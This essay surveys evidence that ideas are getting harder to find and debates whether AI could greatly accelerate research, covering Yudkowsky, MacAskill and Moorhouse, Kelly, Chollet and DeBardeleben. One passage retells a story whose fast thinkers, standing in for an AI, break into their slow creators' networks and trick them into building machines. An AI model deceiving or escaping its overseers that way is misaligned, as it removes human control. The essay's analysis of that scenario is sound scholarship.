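Crawford's essay traces a model of this kind to the economist Samuel Kortum. In drug research, Jack Scannell calls it the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a new drug has to compete with the good ones doctors already prescribe. The chemists would be more likely to find a good drug if a new technique gave them a fresh set of compounds to test. Something similar may have happened in cancer research, where productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial dropped from more than eight to just over one.

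A different mechanism is a growing burden of knowledge, which would lead people to start making discoveries later, specialise more narrowly and rely more on colleagues who know other parts of the field. In a 2009 paper, Benjamin Jones found that inventors were taking out their first patent at a later age, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams.

Longer training can account for only a small part of the measured fall in research productivity. Five more years of study would shorten a 40-year career by an eighth, and most years of study don't appear in a company's R&D budget anyway. Larger teams could matter much more. If an invention that once took one engineer now takes four specialists, productivity falls by three quarters unless the invention is also better.

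Jones's three trends could also have institutional causes. People may take out their first patent later because universities demand more qualifications for the same work. Teams may grow because funders prefer large projects. The trends are good evidence that inventors' careers have changed, but they don't show how much of that change is due to the growth of knowledge.

### Disputes over what the figures measure

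Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on how an idea is defined. Research productivity fell 18-fold if an idea is a fixed percentage increase in the number of transistors on a chip, but rose 64,197-fold if it is a fixed number of added transistors, because chips gained vastly more transistors each year in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom et al. used percentages for chips and crops but absolute gains for life expectancy, without a consistent rule for choosing between them.

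Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about definitions. They call their own definition convenient and write that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They used absolute gains for life expectancy because it has risen by a steady 1.8 years per decade in the United States since 1950.

The objection is strong for chips, where changing the unit reverses the result, but weaker for corn and the economy, where it only makes the fall in research productivity smaller. Guzey and colleagues themselves argue that crop yields, and total factor productivity since 1950, grew by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If farmers gain the same number of bushels per acre every year while the effective number of corn-seed researchers rises 23-fold, each researcher adds far fewer bushels than before. The same reasoning applies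 to the economy.

Guzey and his co-authors also reject total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. Total factor productivity fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Free products make the problem worse. Wikipedia, for example, reduced measured output by replacing encyclopedias that people used to buy, even though readers gained.

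This is a good reason to distrust the figure for any one decade. It is less convincing as an objection to a 41-fold fall over eight decades, because most of that fall comes from the growth of research effort. If the statistics captured all progress in the 1930s but only a quarter of it today, research productivity would still have fallen about tenfold. For productivity to have stayed constant, true progress today would have to be 23 times as fast as in the 1930s.

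*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a larger challenge to this view. It uses 45 years of patent data on all US firms to examine separately how research leads to ideas, measured by patents, and how ideas lead to growth. It finds no general decline in patents per unit of research input, and the average has risen. Firms whose patenting grew faster also became more productive faster, and this link stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined.

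An article in Asterisk gives the rival explanation that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. If so, part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured comes from markets rather than research. This affects how much adding researchers, including artificial ones, would speed up growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that more and better researchers are the obvious remedy if the main constraint is lower gains per researcher. They would help much less if firms struggle to turn inventions into growth.

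However, patents are a doubtful measure of ideas. A firm can file several for what it would once have filed as one, or file them mainly to block competitors. The steady link between patents and productivity is evidence against the suspicion that patents have become worthless, but it doesn't rule it out. If all firms padded their patent counts at an increasing rate, those with more real inventions would still grow faster than the rest, while growth would fall further and further below the level expected from patent counts. Fort and colleagues found this pattern. Their study weakens the claim that ideas have become harder to find, but overturning it would require a measure of each patent's importance.

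Crawford accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that stagnation follows. Growth is the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, so it can stay steady if the number of researchers rises as fast as their productivity falls. Chip density, for example, kept doubling on schedule while research productivity fell 18-fold.

The reply is that this requires many people. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. *Something is getting harder to find but it's not ideas* describes the worry that this doubling becomes impossible if the research population ages and shrinks. Crawford is right that the measurements don't show that stagnation is inevitable, but they do suggest that avoiding it takes more and more research effort.

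### Telling waste from difficulty

Research productivity falls whether research becomes more wasteful or discoveries become harder. The blog Nintil raises the possibility that some chip companies, such as Intel, simply got worse at research. When only Intel is counted, research productivity fell 347-fold. But that number is a poor guide to Intel's competence because it mostly reflects the company's growth from a start-up into a very large company. In 1971, Intel was tiny and did only 0.4% of the industry's research.

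Guzey and colleagues try to explain away the industry's whole 18-fold figure. They start with the 8-fold figure that excludes unrelated research, and suppose that half the remaining semiconductor research concerned other uses, such as solar cells. A fall in the average talent of chip researchers, as the best people moved into software, could account for the remaining factor of four. Finally, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies made researchers half as effective, which would mean that ideas had become twice as easy to find.

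They present this as an exercise and don't believe that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The assumption about talent is particularly generous, since Bloom and colleagues already give less weight to people who earn less. The assumption about bureaucracy differs because it accepts that the industry needed twice as many researchers, but attributes the increase to friction instead of intrinsic difficulty. Spending and transistor counts can't show which explanation is right.

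The two causes combine in a simple way:

research productivity = share of effort not wasted × progress per unit of useful effort

If the chip industry had wasted 20% of its effort in 1971 and 60% in 2014, the useful share would have halved, from 80% to 40%. Waste would then explain a factor of two, leaving a factor of nine unexplained. For waste to explain the full factor of 18, the industry would have had to waste at least 94% of its effort by 2014, even if it wasted nothing in 1971. That is hard to believe of companies that kept doubling the density of their chips. It is a little easier to imagine in basic research, where funders may be missing breakthroughs.

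Wasting a constant share of effort, however large, has no effect on the trend in research productivity. A field that always wasted 80% of its effort would achieve a fifth of what it could, but its productivity would decline at the same percentage rate as that of a perfectly run field facing the same problems. The measurements are therefore relevant to whether waste has grown, but of little use for estimating how much research institutions waste today.

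Bloom and colleagues tested the effect of one growing kind of waste, researchers duplicating one another's work. They assumed, without measuring it, that doubling the number of researchers raises useful effort by only 68%. The yearly decline in research productivity then slows from 5.3% to 4.1% for the whole economy and from 6.8% to 5.1% for chips. Duplication is only one of many frictions. They also mention that established firms may do more research just to defend their market position, and that a fall in the publicly funded share of research may have hurt productivity by reducing basic science. Better policy could in principle reverse either trend.

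Separating waste from difficulty would take different data, most directly a record of particular losses over several decades, such as the share of research time spent on proposals or the share of projects that repeat unpublished work. The estimates of time spent on grant proposals in the United States and Australia describe single periods, so they can't show whether the loss has grown. A survey repeated every five years would show how it changed.

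Another approach is to compare laboratories that work on the same problem at the same time. They face the same intrinsic difficulty, so large differences in what they achieve with similar staff and equipment would point to friction. Harder problems would be the more likely cause of a decline in productivity if the best-run laboratories declined as fast as the average, while friction would be more likely if they held steady and the others fell behind. Researchers would have to choose the well-run laboratories in advance, by how they are organised, because choosing them by their results would also select laboratories that were lucky.

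Another useful comparison is between fields of different ages. A young field still has most of its easy discoveries ahead of it, but its researchers depend on the same universities, funders and journals as everyone else. A field that opened in 2010 should therefore have started out about as productive as one that opened in 1950 if the exhaustion of easy discoveries is to blame, but less productive from the start if waste has grown. The comparison works only if new fields don't start out harder than old ones did. The burden of knowledge gives a reason to doubt that, since someone who wants to work on gene editing, for example, first has to learn a good deal of molecular biology.

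## The view that the obstacles are human and a more capable reasoner would escape them

Comparing human laboratories can't show how research would go without human limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, tries to work this out by argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks whether an AI that improves its own design would keep getting good returns on the effort. The answer depends partly on how strong a competitor human science is. He concludes that human science is much weaker than the number of scientists suggests, mostly for reasons that needn't apply to other kinds of mind.

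### From poor scaling to human causes

Yudkowsky starts from his impression that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists grew enormously. Discoveries keep coming, so science hasn't run out of things to find, but an extra decade seems to add far more than extra people do. He admits that he sees most fields from a great distance, but the growth figures from Bloom and colleagues support his impression.

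Yudkowsky then considers several explanations, starting with those most favorable to scientists. One is that problems get harder and fields add people at just the pace needed to keep progress steady. He finds this hard to believe because nobody sets that pace. Intel can plan its hiring around a published roadmap, but a scientific field's funding depends on politics.

This objection is weaker than it looks. In the growth model described earlier, progress speeds up with the number of researchers R and slows down as ideas A accumulate. If R grows by a steady percentage, progress settles at

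growth rate of A = δ × growth rate of R ÷ β

without any coordination. When progress runs ahead of this rate, ideas get harder faster than researchers multiply, and it slows down again. Bloom and colleagues put δ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 when they allow for duplicated work, so if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. Steady progress is therefore what one would expect if problems were getting harder.

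Another possibility is that discoveries have to come in order, because each builds on the last. Once the best people are working on the best problems, extra scientists have little to do. Yudkowsky points out that if either of these explanations is right, an AI that spreads onto more computers will gain little more than humanity gains from hiring more scientists. But if discoveries come in a fixed order, thinkers who need a tenth of the time for each step will speed up research more than a thousand extra thinkers would, unless the steps are slow experiments.

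In the remaining explanations, people are the obstacle. Yudkowsky mentions Max Planck's remark that new theories win when their opponents die. He also wonders why a ten-person start-up often seems as innovative as a corporation of 10,000, and suggests that an organisation allows only a few people to be important. Most cynically, he suggests that society knows how to produce PhDs and papers but not scientists, because the real skill passes from teacher to student in a few old traditions.

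Yudkowsky thinks science scales poorly mainly because of "problems of the human scientific bureaucracy and process", which a single AI running on more hardware might not have. He adds that this kind of sociology isn't his field. His argument is weak in that he has no measurement to separate the effects of human failings from those of harder problems.

### Kasparov against the World

His main example of poor scaling is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played over the internet against a team that chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars advised them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

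The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, so cooperation clearly helped, but thousands of people still lost to one. Yudkowsky attributes this to the difference between thinking and talking. A team member who understood a position couldn't copy that understanding into a hundred other heads, have each explore a different variation, and merge the results. He thinks AIs probably could.

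In a later footnote, Yudkowsky reports that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum during the game, which let him see their reasoning without revealing his own. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this weakens the evidence substantially. The contest was also uneven because Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players and because, after the tenth move, the organisers asked the team's official advisers to stop coordinating. Computer analysis later showed that the team could still have drawn until its 54th move.

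The game also shows that organisation helps. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, kept a shared tree of the variations people had analysed, so that they duplicated less work. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. People can therefore reduce at least some of the friction of working in large groups themselves.

### What holds human researchers back

Yudkowsky thinks an AI could compete with humanity using far less than about 10²⁶ operations per second. That figure is an estimate of humanity's total thinking power, obtained by multiplying 7 billion people by 100 billion neurons each, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 signals per second. The brain of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the last century, was not visibly much larger than average, so the same amount of computing could support at least 7 billion von Neumanns who read one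 another's minds. Human science achieves far less than such a group could.

Yudkowsky lists seven inefficiencies that help explain the gap. The right-hand column sorts them by the kind of limit involved.

| Inefficiency | Kind of limit |
|---|---|
| People share ideas through speech and other slow channels, so listeners have to rebuild them | Communication |
| Every scientist spends years learning what others already know | Copying |
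| Scientists don't work 24 hours a day | Speed |
| They spend part of their working hours on other things | Speed |
| Only part of a scientist's brain works on the problem | Speed |
| Some professionals may never contribute to important progress | Judgement and copying |
| Bureaucracies discard useful contributions and steer able people towards minor problems | Judgement |

A machine would most clearly escape the limits on speed and copying. A scientist who spends half of a 40-hour week on research does 20 hours of it, while a machine could do 168, or about eight times as many. Copying could save even more time, because a laboratory that had trained one expert system could run as many copies as its computers allowed. The advantage is less clear for judgement, because a machine can still spend its hours on an unimportant problem, and its owners can still ignore its best idea.

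Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to a scientific problem after these deductions. The list gives some support to that claim but much less to his explanation of why science scales badly, because scientists already had to sleep, talk to each other and go to school in 1930. Only losses that have grown since then could help explain the poor scaling, such as longer training, heavier bureaucracy or the effort of keeping up with more colleagues.

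### Learning more from each observation

Even a very fast thinker may have to wait for slow instruments. Yudkowsky answers, in part, that people learn far less from their observations than they could, citing his short story *That Alien Message* as an illustration.

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day stars across the sky begin to change in brightness, one star every second, and people read the changes as a binary message. The message stops after about six weeks and 4.2 million bits. Parts of it nearly repeat, which suggests that they are rows of a picture. Ten years later a second picture arrives, followed by others.

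To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show talented students only the first 32 rows of a picture and check whether the students' theories predict the other 224. After three pictures they have a good account of the physics of another universe, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders turn out to be dim, slow creatures trying to teach humanity their word for "rock". People eventually break into the aliens' computer networks and trick one of them into building tiny machines for them. By then, three days have passed for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity. The humans in the story represent a fast AI, and the aliens represent real humans.

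*That Alien Message* concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. Efficiency has a limit, because one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose a chemist has 100 compounds and knows that exactly one of them kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 50 tests on average. A cleverer chemist could instead test seven pools, with each compound mixed into a different combination of them, and identify the right compound from the pools that work. Seven yes-or-no results can distinguish 128 possibilities, but six can distinguish only 64, so nobody can guarantee success with fewer than seven tests unless they already have reason to exclude some of the compounds.

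The story shows what efficient use of data would look like, but it isn't evidence of how much data real scientists waste. Its author gave the message simple regularities and had the characters guess correctly. He also accepts that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. A few frames of a falling apple may provide a good deal of information about gravity, but they can't be used to find out whether a new drug damages the liver.

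A page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is more practical. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* grants that fast thinking has limited value when something else is slow. If a shopping trip takes three hours and two of them go on travelling by horse, a car that is ten times faster cuts the trip to 72 minutes, which makes it only 2.5 times as fast. But thought can sometimes replace a test or make it cheaper, and the page describes six ways of doing this:

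- Look for the answer in existing observations. Engineers, for example, sometimes train robots entirely in simulation.
- Find a faster test that is about as reliable.
- Run many quick, unreliable tests side by side.
- Run several tests at once and untangle the combined results, as the chemist does with her pools.
- Build faster equipment. Instead of ordering drugs from a laboratory one by one, a researcher might order a single bacterium that makes all of them.
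- Skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true. Early GPS satellites, for example, could run their clocks with or without Einstein's correction.

Each of these works only under certain conditions. If a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time, provided their errors are independent. If all 25 use mice that process a drug differently from people, repeating the test adds almost no information.

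*If Anyone Builds It* cites the Human Genome Project as evidence that people already work around slow steps. The project finished two years early and $300 million below its $3 billion budget, and most of the mapping happened in the final two years, with better methods and equipment. Designers of space probes can't easily try again, so they plan much more carefully than software engineers and include instruments that can run experiments nobody has thought of yet. These examples make it plausible that a better reasoner would need fewer and shorter tests. However, the genome project still took 13 years, and people first had to develop the better equipment.

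### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also expect AI to speed up research enormously, but their case doesn't depend on human failings. They accept that ideas get harder to find and argue that AI research effort will grow fast enough to more than offset this.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution working remotely. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends could multiply the number of equally capable AI researchers by 25 every year, which is growth of 2,400%. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, so they call the AI growth 600 times faster.

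They think that within two decades AI systems will probably be able to do nearly all the thinking that research requires. The comparison matters only once that happens. In their conservative scenario, developers have stopped training ever larger models by then and other improvements have slowed, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how much extra effort would produce a century of progress in ten years, using a δ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. Making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times the effort, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is ten. Ideas would then also get harder ten times as fast, so effort would have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which is 29-fold over the decade. Multiplying the two gives

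21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, and their conservative scenario still exceeds it by a factor of a thousand. They calculate that this scenario would bring more than 300 years of progress if progress depended only on thinking.

The estimate assumes that the loss from adding researchers follows the same formula when effort grows ten-million-fold. The economic data cover an increase of only about 20-fold. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a different model, which they credit to Phil Trammell. In it, researchers first share out the work that is easiest to divide, and after that extra researchers find less and less to do:

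growth rate of A = constant × ln(R)

In the logarithmic model, ten million times the effort raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, or 13 times as fast. The usual formula would make it about 178,000 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Because the effort builds up gradually, the logarithmic model gives only about 70 years of progress over the decade, even if ideas don't get harder to find. According to the footnote, the case "no longer seems clear" in this model.

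Other evidence supports the opposite conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers comes from falling average ability, because the most talented people enter research first. Copies of an AI don't get worse as their number grows. If δ were 0.875 for AI systems, multiplying their effort by 100 would speed up research 56-fold instead of 32-fold.

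The growth in effort is also uncertain. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that larger training runs may bring much smaller improvements than before. The argument could still hold if growth slowed considerably, because it needs effort to roughly double every year, or somewhat more than double once experiments are counted, rather than grow fivefold. It is much more sensitive to errors about how well research divides among many workers.

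### Whether a machine would have the same problems

To the extent that the problems themselves have become harder, poor scaling is not evidence of the human failings Yudkowsky infers from it. If humanity wastes 99% of its research effort and a machine wastes none, the machine starts with a hundredfold advantage. But if each doubling of total factor productivity makes steady growth require ten times the effort, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, two doublings would cancel that advantage. A machine whose effort stayed constant would then progress no faster than people do today.

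Yudkowsky can reply that the machine's effort wouldn't stay constant. An AI could use its results to improve its own design, whereas humans have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains larger or faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth figures support a similar reply. Both replies may be right, but neither depends on universities and journals being badly run. They make it less important whether human institutions caused the slowdown, and more important how fast AI effort can grow and how well it scales.

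AI systems may also have trouble working together. Yudkowsky credits the economist Robin Hanson with asking, for every obstacle to human research, why AIs wouldn't face something similar. He calls the question wise, although he often disagrees with Hanson about the answers. For example, most people have to spend their time on work other than research, and an AI would similarly have to pay for its computers. Yudkowsky answers that it could earn the money with a small part of its computing power, while a person needs a whole brain even for routine work. Someone using Hanson's method would then ask why other AIs wouldn't compete for the same jobs and drive down the pay. Yudkowsky's reply depends on one AI being well ahead of the rest.

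His answer on coordination has the same weakness. A single AI on a large computer might avoid office politics, but several companies with equally good AIs would have commercial reasons to hide results from one another. Even within one company, Yudkowsky notes, processors with narrow connections sometimes work together poorly because each has to redo what another has already done. AI agents that communicate in text have much the same difficulty as people who talk to each other. Copies of an AI start with the same training, but each still has to tell the others what it learns during a project, and somebody has to decide which of a million reports deserve attention.

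Engineers could let AI systems communicate faster by exchanging internal representations directly, which people can't do. Neither Yudkowsky nor MacAskill and Moorhouse offer measurements of how much this would help. An experimenter could give the same research problem to groups of 100 and 1,000 copies, with ten times as much equipment for the larger group. If the larger group progressed only 5.6 times as fast, crowding would be slowing the copies as much as Bloom and colleagues assumed it slows people.

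## The view that experiments, validation and society set the pace

Even if many copies of an AI worked together perfectly, they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this argument in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. The title is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues against a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a tiny machine that can build better machines. Kelly expects that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

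Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the published literature, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a smarter researcher can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations don't remove the wait, because someone has to check the simulated cell against a real one. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's might find something in old data that others had missed, so Kelly goes too far in claiming that they would learn nothing new without a collider.

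Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science and generate questions no human would ask. He makes a good case that breakthroughs won't come overnight, but he doesn't estimate how much faster research could go.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup of a computer program when only part of it runs faster. Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, arguing that AI mainly speeds up thinking and does much less for experiments, expensive infrastructure, and proving that something is safe or correct.

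Suppose a project takes time T, and thinking takes up a share p of it. If thinking becomes s times faster, that part shrinks from pT to pT ÷ s, while the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p).

If thinking takes up five weeks of a 100-week project, making the thinking 100 times faster shortens the project to 95.05 weeks, so it goes only about 1.05 times as fast. If thinking takes up 60 weeks, the same improvement shortens the project to 40.6 weeks, making it about 2.5 times as fast.

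| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The answer depends almost entirely on p, which Kelly doesn't try to measure and which must differ greatly between fields. The calculation also assumes that a better reasoner would run the same experiments as before, on the same equipment.

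### Chollet's argument that bottlenecks keep appearing

François Chollet, who created the machine learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) quotes the essay at length. Chollet's main example is science, which uses its own discoveries to make more of them. He thinks it has nevertheless advanced linearly. Physics, for instance, arguably gained about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000.

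Chollet also thinks some obstacles, such as the burden of knowledge, grow along with a field. He argues that the parts of a system have more trouble coordinating as they become smarter.

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) tried to explain linear progress with a small simulation. He imagined a new field with 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher scored 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

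Chollet concluded that making an impact in a field gets exponentially harder, so exponentially growing resources bring only linear progress. By the same reasoning, a self-improving AI with fixed resources would eventually slow almost to a stop.

His figures don't support the claim that the difficulty is exponential. In an exponential decline, each researcher would score a fixed percentage less than the one before, but here the scores fall by 61% and then by 21%. The early results are much closer to a square-root rule, under which quadrupling the number of researchers doubles their total achievement. Under that rule, exponential growth in researchers would still produce exponential progress, at half the growth rate, until discoveries began to run out.

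Chollet says that he had no data. Bloom and colleagues' measurements are much better evidence that progress takes more and more effort. Chollet's simulation also includes no experiments, so it gives less support to the view that experiments set the pace than to the view that knowledge gets harder to extend.

### The reply that people work around bottlenecks

Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents try to get around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. He accepts that a reasoner needs some experience of the world, but says it doesn't follow that it needs enough to slow progress much. This is a good answer to Kelly as well as to Chollet.

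One of his examples is less convincing. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed the best human players after three days. But a computer can reproduce Go exactly, so the program could play its practice games at computer speed, while biologists have no equally exact simulation of a living cell.

If bottlenecks move, the shares in Amdahl's law change. In the project with 60 weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of experiments, equipment that halves the time for experiments would make the project 1.25 times as fast today. Once thinking takes only 0.6 weeks, the same equipment would cut the project from 40.6 weeks to 20.6, almost doubling its speed. Laboratories would then have a much stronger reason to buy it.

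In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky also guesses how speedups would affect AI research, where most experiments run on computers. He suggests that progress might be 50 times as fast if the researchers thought 1,000 times faster, but at most five times as fast if their computers were 1,000 times faster instead.

If the share of time spent on each task stays fixed, a 50-fold gain from faster thinking would mean that thinking takes up 98% of the time. Computing could then take up only 2%, so making it faster would speed up research by only about 2%. For faster computing to bring anywhere near a fivefold gain, researchers would have to change how they work, for example by testing many designs instead of reasoning about which is best. They seem likely to do so, which is a reason to treat Amdahl's law as describing the first effects of faster thinking and not a permanent limit.

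### Laboratories that close at night

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues both sides of the question. In support of this view, he says that sensors and robotic hands have improved more slowly than computers, so if these trends continued, fast-thinking researchers would soon be waiting for slow equipment. Particle physicists already wait for accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time.

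But most laboratories close overnight so that their researchers can sleep, whereas observatories and accelerators schedule every minute. Yudkowsky infers from this that the speed of people's thinking limits most fields more than the speed of their instruments does. This could also explain why instruments are slow, since a faster one is of little use if its user can't keep up. If thinking became faster, investment would move to instruments.

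The inference works for equipment but not for every experiment, because mice go on ageing and cell cultures go on growing after a laboratory closes for the night. An empty building suggests that the laboratory could run more experiments, but not that it could finish any of them sooner.

Extra capacity can still save time if researchers run experiments side by side. Suppose a project needs five experiments in a row, each lasting eight months, and each has two possible results that determine what to test next. One after another, they take 40 months. A laboratory could instead run every experiment that might be needed, which is

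1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31

and finish in eight months. For ten experiments in a row, it would need 1,023. It would also need to know in advance what each result would lead it to test, which is harder when the results are surprising.

Yudkowsky then objects to his own reply. People can rewrite an algorithm much faster than they can build an accelerator, so an AI could wait a long time for better instruments even if they were well funded. He answers that the world already has a great deal of data and laboratories that make proteins to order. If an AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, he argues, molecular nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) would probably follow very soon.

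He compares a fast AI to a high-speed civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access. Such a civilisation would sometimes have to wait for the outside world, but it would use all its ingenuity to get faster tools. He doesn't expect the total delay to seem very long to people outside.

AlphaFold has since predicted many protein structures. Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, described the achievement as equivalent to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", according to Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Molecular nanotechnology hasn't followed. This suggests that predicting protein structures was a smaller part of the problem than Yudkowsky's argument implies, though it doesn't refute him, because he was thinking of a general reasoner that could act on its own predictions.

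### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, sets aside whether and when AI will outperform scientists. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, asks what would limit science if machines were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer. In mathematics, where checking a proof needs no laboratory, he thinks the change has already begun. Elsewhere he expects four things to stay scarce:

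- **Selection:** deciding which questions and proposals deserve further attention.
- **Physical access:** getting an experiment, measurement or observation.
- **Validation:** working out which claims the evidence supports, and how strongly.
- **Institutional choice:** deciding whether a claim justifies action or an accepted risk, and who answers for the decision.

He illustrates them with a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to narrow them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Staff then have to check the measurements against calibration records and the history of each sample. Finally, a project leader may have to choose between the most informative candidate and the one an urgent mission needs.

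If a lab has time to test only two materials, proposing a million compositions instead of 10,000 wouldn't let it test a third, but choosing better candidates would still help. If each tested material has a 10% chance of working, two independent tests produce at least one success 19% of the time. If better simulations raised each material's chance to 50%, that would rise to 75%. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this kind of gain because the tests take just as long as before.

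More computing doesn't always produce better choices. DeBardeleben describes an experiment in which Pal and colleagues ran a hypothesis-generating system for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts stopped moving further from its starting point, although it kept finding new links among them. At some point, starting afresh or running a real test may be more useful than another round. DeBardeleben also warns that every project in a programme may look sensible while depending on the same mistaken assumption, so he wants facilities to reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the assumption wrong.

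Measurements from OpenAI show how research activity can grow faster than evidence of progress. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, and it reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter. DeBardeleben points out that these measurements are preliminary, that extra computing power may explain some of the rise in experiments, and that more work doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

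He also considers the objection that capable agents should make selection and validation easier too, since both involve reasoning. He agrees that agents can improve the analysis, but answers that inference cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. It also cannot supply authority and public legitimacy, which have to come from an institution.

DeBardeleben is right about measurements, but this doesn't establish how many new ones science needs. He himself thinks machines may eventually extract far more from existing evidence than people do. New measurements matter most where existing data are a poor guide, such as for a material under conditions nobody has tested.

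His point about authority is different because it concerns a limit that people impose for their own protection. He argues that an official's future depends on how well she uses her power, whereas present AI agents have no comparable stake. That is a good reason to keep people responsible for risky decisions, but a society could still choose to delegate those decisions to AI.

### People who have to check and understand the work

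Narayanan and Kapoor also think producing more hypotheses and papers won't help much, because people still have to check and absorb them. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about checking comes from existing software. Even before generative AI, errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and peer reviewers don't normally examine the code behind a paper. Scientists have few incentives to correct a flawed result, whereas companies lose customers if they don't fix faulty software. AI tools can also look for errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects that do, but they think journals and funders would first have to reward such work.

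Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI could solve problems without leaving behind people who understand the solutions, which they compare to using a forklift to lift weights at the gym. They fear that AI could affect other fields the way the mathematician William Thurston affected the study of foliations, a topic in geometry. He proved so many important theorems that other mathematicians began to leave the field. His write-ups were hard to follow, and mathematicians get credit mainly for proving theorems, so newcomers had little reason to join, even though Thurston thought that many interesting questions remained.

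A solution that nobody understands is hard for people to build on in later research. A machine that understood its own results could build on them without human help, which would make the problem less serious. Current systems don't always understand their results. In one experiment that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, a model trained on ten million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well without working out the law of gravity.

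A reader of their essay objected that it describes AI like the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it argues against are predicting very different future systems. The objection is fair, because error-ridden code and missing theories are evidence of what happens when scientists adopt today's tools, and a more capable system might make fewer errors and find better theories. Human checking would still limit the pace of research wherever people insisted on verifying the work themselves.

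### Physical limits and rules that people could change

These writers put very different obstacles together. Some of them nobody can remove, while others would disappear if an institution changed its mind.

| Limit | Example | What could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of a natural process | A cell's metabolism | A different experiment that avoids the wait |
| Events that don't repeat | A missed observation | More instruments in place for the next such event |
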